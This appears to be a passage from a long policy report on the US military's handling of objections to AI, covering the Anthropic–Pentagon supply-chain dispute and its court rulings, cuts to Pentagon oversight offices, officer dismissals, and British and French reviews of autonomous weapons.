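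The brief's signatories argued that Congress wrote the supply-chain law for foreign adversaries who might infiltrate or sabotage American systems. Hegseth had used it against an American company over a policy disagreement, which they called "retribution". According to *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026), they were "gravely concerned" that he had exceeded his authority.

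They also argued that the armed forces would suffer. They wrote that a military "grounded in the rule of law" is weaker when the government acts without a legal basis, and that the public may stop trusting the military to stay within the law. Companies might also avoid working with the Pentagon if a contract dispute could ruin them, which would leave troops with worse technology. Because military platforms already relied on Claude, its sudden removal could disrupt planning and endanger soldiers during operations.

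None of these three reports mentions the officers' brief taking a position on autonomous weapons. Employees of OpenAI and Google, by contrast, wrote in a separate brief that current AI systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". The officers' argument would apply equally if Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for something unrelated to weapons.

Kendall warned in 2016 against leaving autonomous weapons to America's enemies, so his signature also shows that someone can want those weapons and still think Hegseth misused the law.

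The signatories' experience makes them more credible on military readiness than on the meaning of a statute. Replacing software in the middle of a campaign could plausibly cause the disruption they feared, though Trump allowed six months for the change. Their prediction about companies is harder to confirm. Michael said in March that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and by May eight companies had clearance for its most secret networks. The largest AI firms have evidently not all abandoned military work, but these figures would not include a start-up that quietly decided against it.

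The Pentagon took no such step when Google chose not to renew its Project Maven contract after the 2018 protests. Senior defence officials did criticise the company harshly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. Microsoft's brief, as summarised by The Decoder, says the government had publicly used this supply-chain authority only once before 2026, against a foreign company.

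### The letter to Congress

A letter of 5 March to the leaders of the Senate and House armed services committees does discuss autonomous weapons. Its 35 signatories include eight retired generals and admirals, among them Hayden and William Owens, who was vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs in the 1990s. Another is Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral who works at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. Danzig, Del Toro and Peters signed both the letter and the brief.

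*Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) reproduces the letter in full. Like the brief, the letter objects to misuse of the law, and it also defends both of Anthropic's restrictions. The signatories wrote that AI should not power weapons that select and attack targets "without human oversight", and that this view is not a fringe position. They called a ban on such weapons "consistent with" the laws of war, including the rules on distinction and proportionality.

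A restriction can easily be "consistent with" the laws of war, since a country may always be stricter than they require. The letter also says that the Pentagon's published policies "echo the sentiment" of the two restrictions. That overstates how closely Directive 3000.09 matches them, since the directive allows weapons that nobody can stop after launch. The signatories seem to have known that the existing rules fall short, because they asked Congress to close loopholes and write firmer rules.

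Neither document is a survey of retired officers. People who agreed with Hegseth had less reason to file a brief, because government lawyers were already making his case. He also had support from a Trump-aligned think tank, which urged the appeals court in Washington on 10 November not to reconsider its ruling for the Pentagon, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026).

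Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, shared Anthropic's doubts about LLMs in autonomous weapons but still wanted the Pentagon to use companies' models under agreed rules. In a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, he wrote that "painting a bullseye on Anthropic" makes for good headlines, "but everyone loses in the end".

### Was the designation lawful?

The dispute mixed up three questions that have to be answered separately: whether LLMs are reliable enough for autonomous weapons, who should set the limits on their use, and whether the Pentagon could lawfully designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The record of retired officers' positions on these questions is uneven.

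| | Reliable enough? | Who sets the limits? | Was the designation justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief of 22 former leaders | No position reported | No position reported | No, it was a misuse of authority and retribution |
| Letter with eight retired generals and admirals | Supports the restriction, mainly on legal grounds | Congress | No, it departs from the law's purpose |
| Jack Shanahan | No, for any current LLM | Government, industry and universities together | Criticised it as harmful to everyone, without a legal argument in the quoted remarks |

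The courts have reached different conclusions about whether Hegseth acted lawfully, partly because he used two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the challenge to the first designation. In March she temporarily blocked the government's actions, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to EFF (2026), a digital-rights group that supported Anthropic in court. On 27 August she ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the designation violated section 3252 and that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied the company a fair process beforehand.

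The evidence she described was thin. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after the Pentagon had installed it, which the government later backed away from. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had told the press. Yet just after the designation, the Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic and said the two sides were "very close".

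On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 act, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Under this reading, the company's motive does not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She did not think a contractor's open and honest enforcement of its restrictions counts as a supply-chain risk under the act.

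The majority's reading is very broad. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also cited past refusals that the company had since fixed. Every company that makes an LLM trains it, updates it and teaches it to refuse some requests. A defender of the ruling could answer that the secretary must still find a significant risk and conclude that no milder measure is reasonably available, but this won't protect a supplier much if courts defer to him on those findings too.

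The officers' argument that the law was meant for foreign enemies succeeded under the statute that says "adversary", but a similar argument failed under the one that says "any person". Lin accepted their charge of retribution, but the Washington majority did not. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but Lin's ruling struck down the wider ban on doing any business with Anthropic.

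Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

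### Reliability and the right to decide

The two sides disagreed less about reliability than the fight suggests. At the February meeting, Hegseth did not tell Anthropic that its models were unsafe or its fears silly. Michael told the podcast that autonomy would be real "someday" and that early versions were appearing, which is compatible with Amodei's view that today's models aren't good enough. If both sides had wanted only to settle whether the models were reliable enough, they could have agreed on tests and an acceptable error rate for each use.

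A test could not have settled the surveillance dispute, though. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mostly because he thought Claude would make mistakes, but mass surveillance would worry him even if Claude did it perfectly. Michael complained that Anthropic would not let the Pentagon "bulk-collect public information on people" with its system. They disagreed about what the government should be allowed to do, and a software company has no special expertise in that question.

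A supplier has special knowledge of how its product fails. An aircraft maker can tell the Air Force how much weight a wing will bear, and the Air Force would be foolish to ignore that limit, but the maker cannot forbid a general to overload the aircraft in an emergency. On this analogy, Anthropic should report what Claude can't do reliably, and the government should decide whether to take the risk. The analogy fails if the supplier would be helping to kill people wrongly, because a company, like a person, may refuse to do that.

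In a separate brief, former national security officials offered a way to respect both claims. The Society for the Rule of Law quotes them as saying that Anthropic may configure its products as it sees fit for lawful uses and the Pentagon may refuse to buy them, but the government may not punish the company for its beliefs. Lin likewise said the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. Under this approach, the dispute would have ended in February with a cancelled contract, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

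However, it would not have limited autonomous weapons. If competitors accept all lawful uses, Anthropic's refusal affects only which company's model goes into the weapon. One company's contract gives very little protection to an officer who thinks no LLM should select targets.

"All lawful uses" does not provide much protection either. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can change its own rules. Executive branch lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, often in secret. For example, after September 2001 the National Security Agency, which Hayden then ran, began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk without court orders, and government lawyers told him that this was legal.

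In their letter, he and seven other retired officers agreed with Michael that a private company should not set the limits, but they didn't want the Pentagon to set them through a contract either. They wanted Congress to write them into law, with a public debate. Michael would have little reason to object in principle, since Congress is part of elected government, as the president is. The Senate committee's June draft, which Congress had not passed by early December, would do part of what they asked.

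## What happens to officers and offices that object from inside?

The officers who criticised Hegseth over Anthropic had already retired. People still in the armed forces have also objected to military AI, but mostly in internal documents that the public rarely sees unless someone leaks them. Defense News reported that Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the September hearing in Washington that information about military AI has often come from reporters and whistleblowers. The known cases are therefore probably a small and uneven sample of these objections.

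### Faulty software and slow adoption

In July 2025 the Army hired Anduril to build a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, a network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Palantir was one of Anduril's partners. On 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer, wrote in an internal memo that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance, and that the Army could not see what users were doing. One application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. Chiulli wrote that an enemy might gain lasting access undetected, and that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk".

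Breaking Defense and Reuters reported the memo about a month later. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the memo was part of a process that had helped the Army find and reduce vulnerabilities. Anduril called the findings an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said its own platform had no vulnerabilities. The Army went ahead with the network, and no public report suggests that it punished Chiulli.

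If Garciga's account is accurate, the objection worked as it should, because an official whose job was to look for flaws found them early enough to fix. But Garciga's reply gave no test results, so outsiders had to take his word that the flaws had been fixed.

A second objection came from much lower in the ranks. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen uncrewed boats running Anduril's software had failed during a Navy exercise off California that May. In a follow-up report, Navy personnel warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software. Anduril answered that failures are a normal part of developing weapons. This is true, but it is unclear what the Navy changed in response to the report.

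Nicolas Chaillan, a civilian who was the Air Force's first chief software officer, thought the Pentagon was moving too slowly. He announced his resignation on LinkedIn in September 2021, complaining that leaders had not funded his work and had put officers without technical experience in charge of large software projects. The next month he told the Financial Times that the United States had "no competing fighting chance" against China in 15 to 20 years, which he blamed partly on long debates about AI ethics.

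Chaillan drew on his own experience in the job, which supports his complaints about money and staffing much better than it supports a forecast about China. That December the Pentagon created a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to unite its scattered AI work, but nobody has shown that his resignation prompted it. He later founded Ask Sage, which sells generative AI to government agencies, so he profited from the faster adoption he had called for. Preston Dunlap, the Air Force's chief architect, resigned in April 2022 with a similar public complaint about bureaucracy.

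None of these people objected to letting a machine decide to kill, and there is no public record of an American general or admiral resigning over autonomous weapons. Chiulli's objection was also fairly easy to accept because the Army could repair the flaws and keep the network, whereas accepting an officer's objection that a weapon should not exist would mean giving up the weapon.

Warnings can also fail without anyone punishing the person who gives them, as the analyst's 2019 note about the site at Minab did.

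### The responsible-AI division

Some offices exist to find problems with a tool before it reaches the troops. One that does this for AI is the Responsible AI Division of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The division helps the rest of the Pentagon apply the six tenets of responsible AI that Kathleen Hicks issued in 2021.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's work on responsible AI on 14 October 2026. A 2023 memo had authorised ten posts for this work, including one for an AI ethicist, and the Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled three by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles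 to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Its organisers said they had been busy with other things, such as guidance on generative AI. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems that more collaboration could have helped with.

The office reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, when the reorganisation moved it to the under secretary for research and engineering, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The under secretary, Emil Michael, is also responsible for removing barriers to fielding AI. If the division's staff think a project needs more testing, they now have to persuade a chain of command that leads to him.

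Hegseth's January strategy also changed the meaning of responsible AI, the division's subject. According to GAO, which quotes the strategy, responsible AI now includes using models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military uses. Anthropic's two restrictions would therefore count against responsible AI, though the policy's earlier tenets were mostly about testing, trust and oversight.

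Some of this began before Hegseth. The council stopped meeting in late 2024, around the end of the Biden administration. That November, the DoD Office of Inspector General reported that the AI office's AI policy and its plan for carrying out its adoption strategy were overdue. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report on the workforce, had found that the Pentagon could not fully identify its AI workers. GAO's recommendations on that subject were still open in May 2026.

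Officials told GAO that the division's task was to speed up AI adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring. Owen Daniels of CSET, a Georgetown research centre, told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same thing as "operationally effective AI". On that view, leaving seven posts empty could slow the adoption Hegseth wants.

### What ten answers can show

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including all the services except the Coast Guard, and asked each about one AI project. The projects' tasks included recognising targets, processing surveillance and helping people make tactical decisions. Most teams had taken at least the first steps towards the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report. But six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the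 project in operations, four said its requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it continuously after deployment.

The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, so the survey covered fewer than 3 per cent of them. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, it could say very little about the others:

| Answer | Officials, out of ten | Share of all projects it would be compatible with, at 95 per cent confidence |
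|---|---|---|
| Identified operational risks | 6 | 26–88% |
| Requirements not aligned with the tenets | 4 | 12–74% |
| Did not know about continuous monitoring | 3 | 7–65% |

GAO did not draw its sample at random, so even these wide ranges imply more certainty than the survey supports. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a post on a little-known site that summarises the review, notes that GAO calls the survey "nongeneralizable". But officials from at least four projects did report this gap in their own projects.

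The six teams that identified risks may have been more careful, because every weapon has risks and a team that reports none may not have looked. The four teams whose requirements did not match the tenets are more worrying. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) puts this more strongly, reporting that these teams said none of their requirements matched. However, the tenets come from a memo and are not binding, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage.

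Some of the comments are more useful than the counts because they describe problems that GAO could check directly, regardless of the sample size. A Marine Corps respondent said that tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, where much of the work on targeting takes place. An Air Force respondent said that companies did not reveal enough about the data and algorithms in their proprietary models.

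GAO recommended that the office give the council a charter and deal with its staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed. It had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ, but that was only eight days after the review came out.

### Civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme lost much more. After strikes that killed civilians in Syria and Afghanistan, the Pentagon adopted a plan in August 2022 with 133 actions to prevent and investigate such deaths, to be completed by the end of September 2025. Part of the plan addressed how people misidentify targets. The Army revived a school for red teams, whose members look for reasons why a planned attack might be wrong. Joint Special Operations Command, which Admiral Bradley led before his present post, developed its own training on cognitive bias, which anyone who expects software to be right needs, and put it into mission rehearsals.

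On 13 May 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) reported that in February 2025 the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army each sent Hegseth proposals to eliminate or greatly reduce the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the programme's main office. The Army also proposed abolishing the plan and the policy behind it. That May, the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the center to exist. Congress has not repealed it.

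Hegseth had announced no decision on the proposals by April 2026, but the programme shrank anyway. The Army stopped paying for red-team instructors and for a database of civilian harm that was due to begin operating that October. A steering committee co-chaired by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs met seven times by December 2024 and then stopped meeting. One regional or functional command had given up most of its civilian-harm staff by March 2025. An official at another command said they did not want to spend resources on a programme that might change significantly.

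Once superiors proposed cutting these offices, managers stopped hiring, staff looked for other jobs, and commands put off writing rules. None of this required an order to close the offices, so a junior officer who wanted to object would have had no decision to challenge.

Officials on the Joint Staff and in the commands warned the inspector general that losing the money and staff raised the risk of civilian deaths, failed strikes, wasted munitions, damaged alliances and longer wars. Yet in his formal response to the draft report, the vice director of the Joint Staff asked the inspector general to delete several criticisms of the programme's management and to add that the Pentagon continued to meet its legal duties. He may have sincerely disagreed with the warnings, but the frankest comments came from officials the inspector general did not name.

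Explaining the Pentagon's position, the under secretary for policy said the center complied with the law because it still had full-time staff, and that the center and the wider policy should reflect "current leadership's priorities and direction". He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. The inspector general disagreed, because the law requires the center to carry out particular duties, not just to have employees.

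The programme was already behind schedule before the cuts. Officials from 14 organisations had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee did not settle who was responsible for each action until the last year. The inspector general judged that none of the plan's 11 objectives was complete in February 2025, though more than half were mostly complete.

The inspector general finished gathering evidence in September 2025, five months before the war with Iran. In May 2026, Admiral Cooper dismissed reports of civilian casualties in the war and said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept (2026). A working database would have given investigators one place to collect and compare the reports.

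Some critics think the inspector general was too gentle. The center's former chief of harm assessments called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage, and told reporters in July that the remaining staff have no "visibility on operations", according to The Intercept. Just Security, a legal journal, raised doubts about the office's independence. President Trump had dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025. A federal judge later found that Trump had broken the law by removing Storch and other inspectors general without the required notice, but did not reinstate them. Even if political pressure softened the report, it still contained findings that Pentagon leaders rejected.

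Democrats in Congress have repeated the legal argument. Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader in May that the service was "in violation of the law right now", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. Stars and Stripes (2026) wrote more cautiously that the Pentagon may be violating the law. The inspector general's position is closer to the Stars and Stripes wording. The inspector general found that staff and tools were missing, and inferred that the Pentagon may not be able to do what the law requires.

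### Weapons testers and military lawyers

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge their own weapons. The office approves plans for testing major weapons in realistic conditions and reports the results to Congress and the defense secretary. On 27 May 2025, Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to get weapons to troops quickly, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year.

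The services have a reason to present their own weapons favourably, and an independent tester who repeats some of their work can catch this, although duplication is a real problem when two offices run the same trial. CNN reported in June 2025, citing anonymous sources, that the cuts came after the office had decided to oversee the testing of Golden Dome, the president's planned missile shield. Hegseth did not mention that decision when he gave his reason for the cuts, but if it contributed, the office lost staff partly for doing its job.

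Testing earlier and in smaller rounds is also a better way to save time. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes a GAO study of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. These companies involve testers early, test in repeated small rounds and get comments from users throughout. GAO found that the policies covering most Pentagon weapons spending largely lacked these practices. It made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon fully accepted seven. This partly supports Hegseth's complaint that testing is slow, but GAO's remedy gives testers more to do.

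The services' lawyers can object even earlier. They review new weapons, as Directive 3000.09 requires, and advise commanders on whether an attack is lawful. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and sought a new one for the Navy, whose previous top lawyer had already retired. He told reporters he did not want lawyers to be "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". On television, he said he wanted "sound constitutional advice".

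Military lawyers are supposed to obstruct unlawful orders and weapons. A lawyer who invents objections obstructs lawful orders too, and a secretary may want someone with better judgment. Federal law forbids Pentagon officials to interfere with the independent advice that these lawyers give to the heads of their services, but it does not stop a secretary from replacing them. The successors know why their predecessors were removed. In August, The Intercept listed the removals among the measures that weakened protection of civilians. No public account suggests that either lawyer had objected to an AI weapon.

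| Office | What it lost | The Pentagon's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Division | Seven of ten posts empty in February 2026 | Reorganisation |
| Civilian-harm programme | Staff, database funding, red-team instructors, committee meetings | New leaders' priorities, with reviews under way |
| Operational test office | About half its staff in May 2025 | Duplication and delay |
| Services' top lawyers | The heads of the Army and Air Force legal branches in February 2025 | Better advice and fewer "roadblocks" |

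The four offices have lost capacity for different reasons. Some are ordinary, and none is a complaint about an objection to AI. An AI targeting tool could still need all four offices, and if one misses a fault, the others are now less likely to catch it.

### Did anyone lose a post for caution about AI?

At least 20 generals, admirals and civilian defence leaders have been fired or have left since Hegseth took office, according to CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out*. No public account ties any of these departures to caution about AI. Admiral Bradley urged care in May 2026, and no public account links his remarks to any penalty.

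The firings are weaker evidence than they sound, because the reasons are mostly secret. *Ex-military officials raise alarm over leadership departures from the Pentagon*, by Lawrence for NPR, reports that Hegseth has not publicly explained them, though he has said separately that he is ridding the armed forces of diversity hires and "woke". He has also removed officers from promotion lists after others had vetted them, and those officers may never learn why.

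When the press has found likely reasons for senior officers' dismissals, they have concerned subjects other than battlefield AI. Before his nomination, Hegseth said General Charles Q. Brown, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, should be fired, and criticised him over diversity policies. Trump fired Brown in February 2025. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse lost his post as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency that August, two months after the agency's early assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme. In October 2026 the Pentagon fired Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, a senior planner, over accusations that he had leaked classified information (Stewart, 2026, *Senior US general fired, accused of leaking classified information*).

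Some of the officers who lost their jobs had pressed for faster change. As head of the Air Force in 2020, Brown called his main strategy paper *Accelerate Change or Lose*. Admiral Lisa Franchetti, whom Hegseth removed as head of the Navy on the day Brown was dismissed, had made wider use of robotic and autonomous systems by 2027 one of her main goals. Scepticism about AI is therefore an unlikely reason for either dismissal.

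Dan Driscoll's resignation as Army secretary in 2026 complicates that story further. Driscoll, a civilian and Trump appointee, had promoted cheap drones and said in 2025 that the Army wanted to buy at least a million within two or three years. A person close to him told NPR that in a last meeting with Trump, he said Hegseth's arbitrary firings of very good people were making it harder to modernise the armed forces. He reportedly also said the United States was losing the war with Iran.

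NPR relied on one unnamed person for this account, and Driscoll had not replied to its reporter. Driscoll also had reasons to resent Hegseth, since people had speculated that Driscoll might replace him. The reported remarks do not mention AI. If the account is right, though, the dismissals may be slowing the kind of change that Hegseth wants. Nothing suggests that Driscoll's warning changed the policy.

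### Do dismissals make officers less candid?

Officers who watch colleagues lose their jobs may keep their own doubts to themselves, including doubts about AI, even if the dismissals had nothing to do with AI. Kruse, for example, lost his post after an unwelcome assessment. An officer with bad test results for a favoured drone could reasonably have concluded that reporting them was risky.

A dismissal probably makes other officers more cautious if the secretary of defense doesn't explain it. In June 2008, Secretary Robert Gates removed the civilian and military heads of the Air Force and publicly cited an investigation into the service's poor handling of nuclear weapons, so other officers could see which failure to avoid. If a secretary gives no reason, a cautious officer may avoid anything that could displease him.

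Even retired officers now have some reason to hesitate before speaking out. In January 2026 Hegseth censured Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and moved to reduce his retired rank and pay after Kelly reminded troops in a video that they may refuse illegal orders. A federal judge temporarily blocked the penalty the next month. Unlike most retired officers, Kelly had the money and fame to fight the case.

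Hegseth's defenders can reply that civilian control means choosing one's advisers. Voters elect a president to carry out policies, and a general who works against those policies from inside frustrates the voters too. Truman fired General MacArthur in 1951 for publicly challenging his strategy in Korea, and most historians think he was right. An adviser whom the secretary trusts may also be able to warn him more bluntly, since he will not dismiss the warnings as sabotage. General Caine may give such warnings in private.

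The reply is right that the president may dismiss generals, but the remaining ones may not speak freely. The reply is also weaker for the offices, because Congress created the civilian-protection center and the test office by law, partly so that a secretary would hear things he might prefer not to. He can choose who leads them, but voters also elected the Congress that required the offices.

When people become less willing to report mistakes, the effect depends on how many of them are checking. Suppose ten people review a target, and each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a mistake and reporting it. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 97 per cent. If fear halves each person's chance, it falls to 80 per cent. With a single reviewer, it falls from 30 per cent to 15. Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one before the war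 with Iran. If that person also became reluctant to speak, the chance of a mistake being reported would fall further.

All these numbers except the size of the team are invented, and nobody has published real ones. Researchers could start by anonymously surveying officers on whether they held back an objection in the past year and why. If fear is the cause, more officers should report holding back after a dismissal, especially in the command that lost its leader. Surveys from before 2025 would help, since some officers have always kept quiet to protect their careers.

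Counts of formal objections are harder to interpret. The Pentagon could count how often officials refused approval in a senior review, lawyers objected to a weapon or testers reported a serious fault. A fall in those counts might mean that officers were afraid to object, or only that the weapons had improved. Investigators would have to check what went wrong later. If objections fell while failures in the field rose, and interviews showed that people had known of the faults and said nothing, there would be strong evidence of fear. If failures fell as well, Hegseth could fairly say that he had removed obstacles rather than warnings.

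The Senate committee's draft includes a repository of failures and near misses, which would provide the later half of that record. The earlier half, the objections, should already be in the Pentagon's files, though Congress would probably need to see the classified objections for itself.

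## How do other countries' armed forces and governments handle such warnings?

American officers nominated for senior posts promise to give senators their personal views. Officers elsewhere rarely have to do that in public, so their doubts about military AI emerge through other channels, such as a parliamentary inquiry in Britain, a standing ethics committee in France and an army newspaper in China. Ukraine is settling many of the same questions while fighting a war.

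### Britain: a parliamentary inquiry

In January 2023 the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, set up a committee on AI in weapon systems. Its members included Lord Houghton, a retired general who had headed the British armed forces until 2016, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary. The committee heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). (Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, sent one of them.)

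By convention, serving officers who appear before such a committee speak for their minister. They are there to explain the policy, not to give their own opinion of it. They also need permission to talk to the press about defence. So if few of them criticise autonomous weapons in public, that is poor evidence that they have no doubts. The best-known remark by a British military chief was a prediction by General Sir Nick Carter, then head of the armed forces, who told Sky News in November 2020 that an army of 120,000 might include 30,000 robots.

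In its December 2023 report, the committee called for human control over the deployment of autonomous weapons to preserve "human moral agency" and comply with the law, the same two reasons General Selva gave in 2017. It wanted Parliament to have a larger role in decisions about these weapons and the government to win "public confidence and democratic endorsement" for them, according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI* (2023). It also recommended a ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Lord Lisvane, who chaired the committee, told Army Technology that AI-enabled intelligence might still inform political and military decisions, but that letting AI make those decisions risked escalation.

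The committee's sharpest criticism was that the Ministry of Defence's 2022 promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" in its use of AI "has not lived up to ...". Inquiries are well suited to finding such gaps because committee members can ask outside experts about a ministry's published promises, then question the ministry about their answers. Houghton, a former military chief, took part in writing the report as a committee member, but it is a collective text, so his membership doesn't show which warnings came from him.

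In February 2024, the UK government published its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, which replied to all 36 of the committee's conclusions and recommendations. Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* reported that the government argued its whole approach was already cautious, and that critics answered it was merely confirming a course it had already chosen.

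The government also declined to adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon system, partly because of a fair worry that a narrow one might soon become outdated. British ministers say the country has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. But without a definition, nobody outside the ministry can tell whether that promise would rule out a drone like the Harpy, which picks out a radar by itself.

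The government promised to keep nuclear weapons under human political control, whatever AI its systems might use. Like most of the American commitments, this promise covers the decision to launch much more fully than it covers warning software.

The Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024 on a motion to "take note" of it (Parallel Parliament, 2024), which let members discuss it without requiring ministers to act. The government that had replied lost office that July. In November 2024, under the new government, the ministry issued a directive on dependable AI that makes named senior people responsible for applying its rules. This goes some way towards the practical implementation the committee had asked for.

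The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 put more emphasis on speed. Sir Richard Barrons, a retired general with interests in defence consultancy, wrote it with two others. The review listed greater use of autonomy and AI as an immediate priority for the conventional forces, and called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to link sensors, commanders and weapons. The government accepted all its recommendations. If people approve the targets, the web is a decision-support system like Maven, and the promise about fully autonomous weapons does not limit it.

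### France: a standing committee with officers on it

France rejected fully autonomous weapons before it asked for ethical advice about them. According to Franceinfo's *Robots tueurs, essaims de drones armés*, Florence Parly, then minister of the armed forces, said in April 2019 that "Terminator" would not march in the Bastille Day parade. She said France would not leave life-or-death decisions to a machine beyond all human control. In January 2020 she set up the Defence Ethics Committee and asked it for an opinion on these weapons.

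A senior judge chairs the committee, and the minister appoints its 18 members. The first vice-chairman was General Henri Bentégeat, a former head of the French armed forces. The members also included a former head of the army, a rear admiral, an air force colonel and a military doctor. Officers therefore helped write the advice, while American officers mostly gave evidence to civilians who wrote the rules.

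The committee's first opinion on these weapons, the Comité d’éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l’intégration de l’autonomie dans les systèmes d’armes létaux* (2021), divides them into two categories, known by their French initials:

- A SALA, or lethal autonomous weapon system, can change its own operating rules beyond the limits set for it, particularly the rules for attacking targets. It can then act without a commander's appraisal of the situation.
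- A SALIA, or lethal weapon system that incorporates autonomy, can identify, classify and attack targets by itself, but only within limits of time, space and other conditions that a commander has set.

Suppose a commander sends armed drones over a five-kilometre square for 40 minutes to destroy artillery guns. Jamming cuts the drones' radio links, and the drones find and attack the guns by themselves. If one gun drives out of the square, a SALIA must let it go unless the commander approves new limits, whereas a SALA could widen the square on its own.

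Under Directive 3000.09, those drones would be autonomous weapons even if they never left the square, because no operator picked out the guns. France therefore rejects a much smaller class of weapons than its language about machines and life-and-death decisions suggests. The opinion quotes official French definitions of fully autonomous weapons as systems that "do not exist to date". In 2020, two French members of parliament had proposed a broader definition of SALA that would include the drones over the square, since it covers any weapon that can choose and attack a target alone in a changing environment.

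Giving up a weapon that nobody has can still be worthwhile. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army used them routinely. But the French refusal does not settle whether a machine may choose a human target within limits a person set earlier, the question that divides most American officers.

The committee gave four reasons for refusing SALA. These weapons would break the chain of command, conflict with the constitutional principle that the state must keep free control of its armed forces, offer no assurance of compliance with the laws of war, and violate French military ethics. The first two reasons would apply even to a SALA that made no mistakes about civilians, because it would still be setting itself a mission that no commander had ordered.

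The committee's conditions for SALIA require a commander to set the objective, area, duration and rules of engagement for every mission. The chain of command must explicitly approve any new limits, however urgent the situation, and one machine may not give another a mission that exceeds the original limits. The committee also warned that commanders might use such weapons too often because they put fewer French soldiers at risk. Better testing would not answer that objection, because the objection gets stronger as the technology improves.

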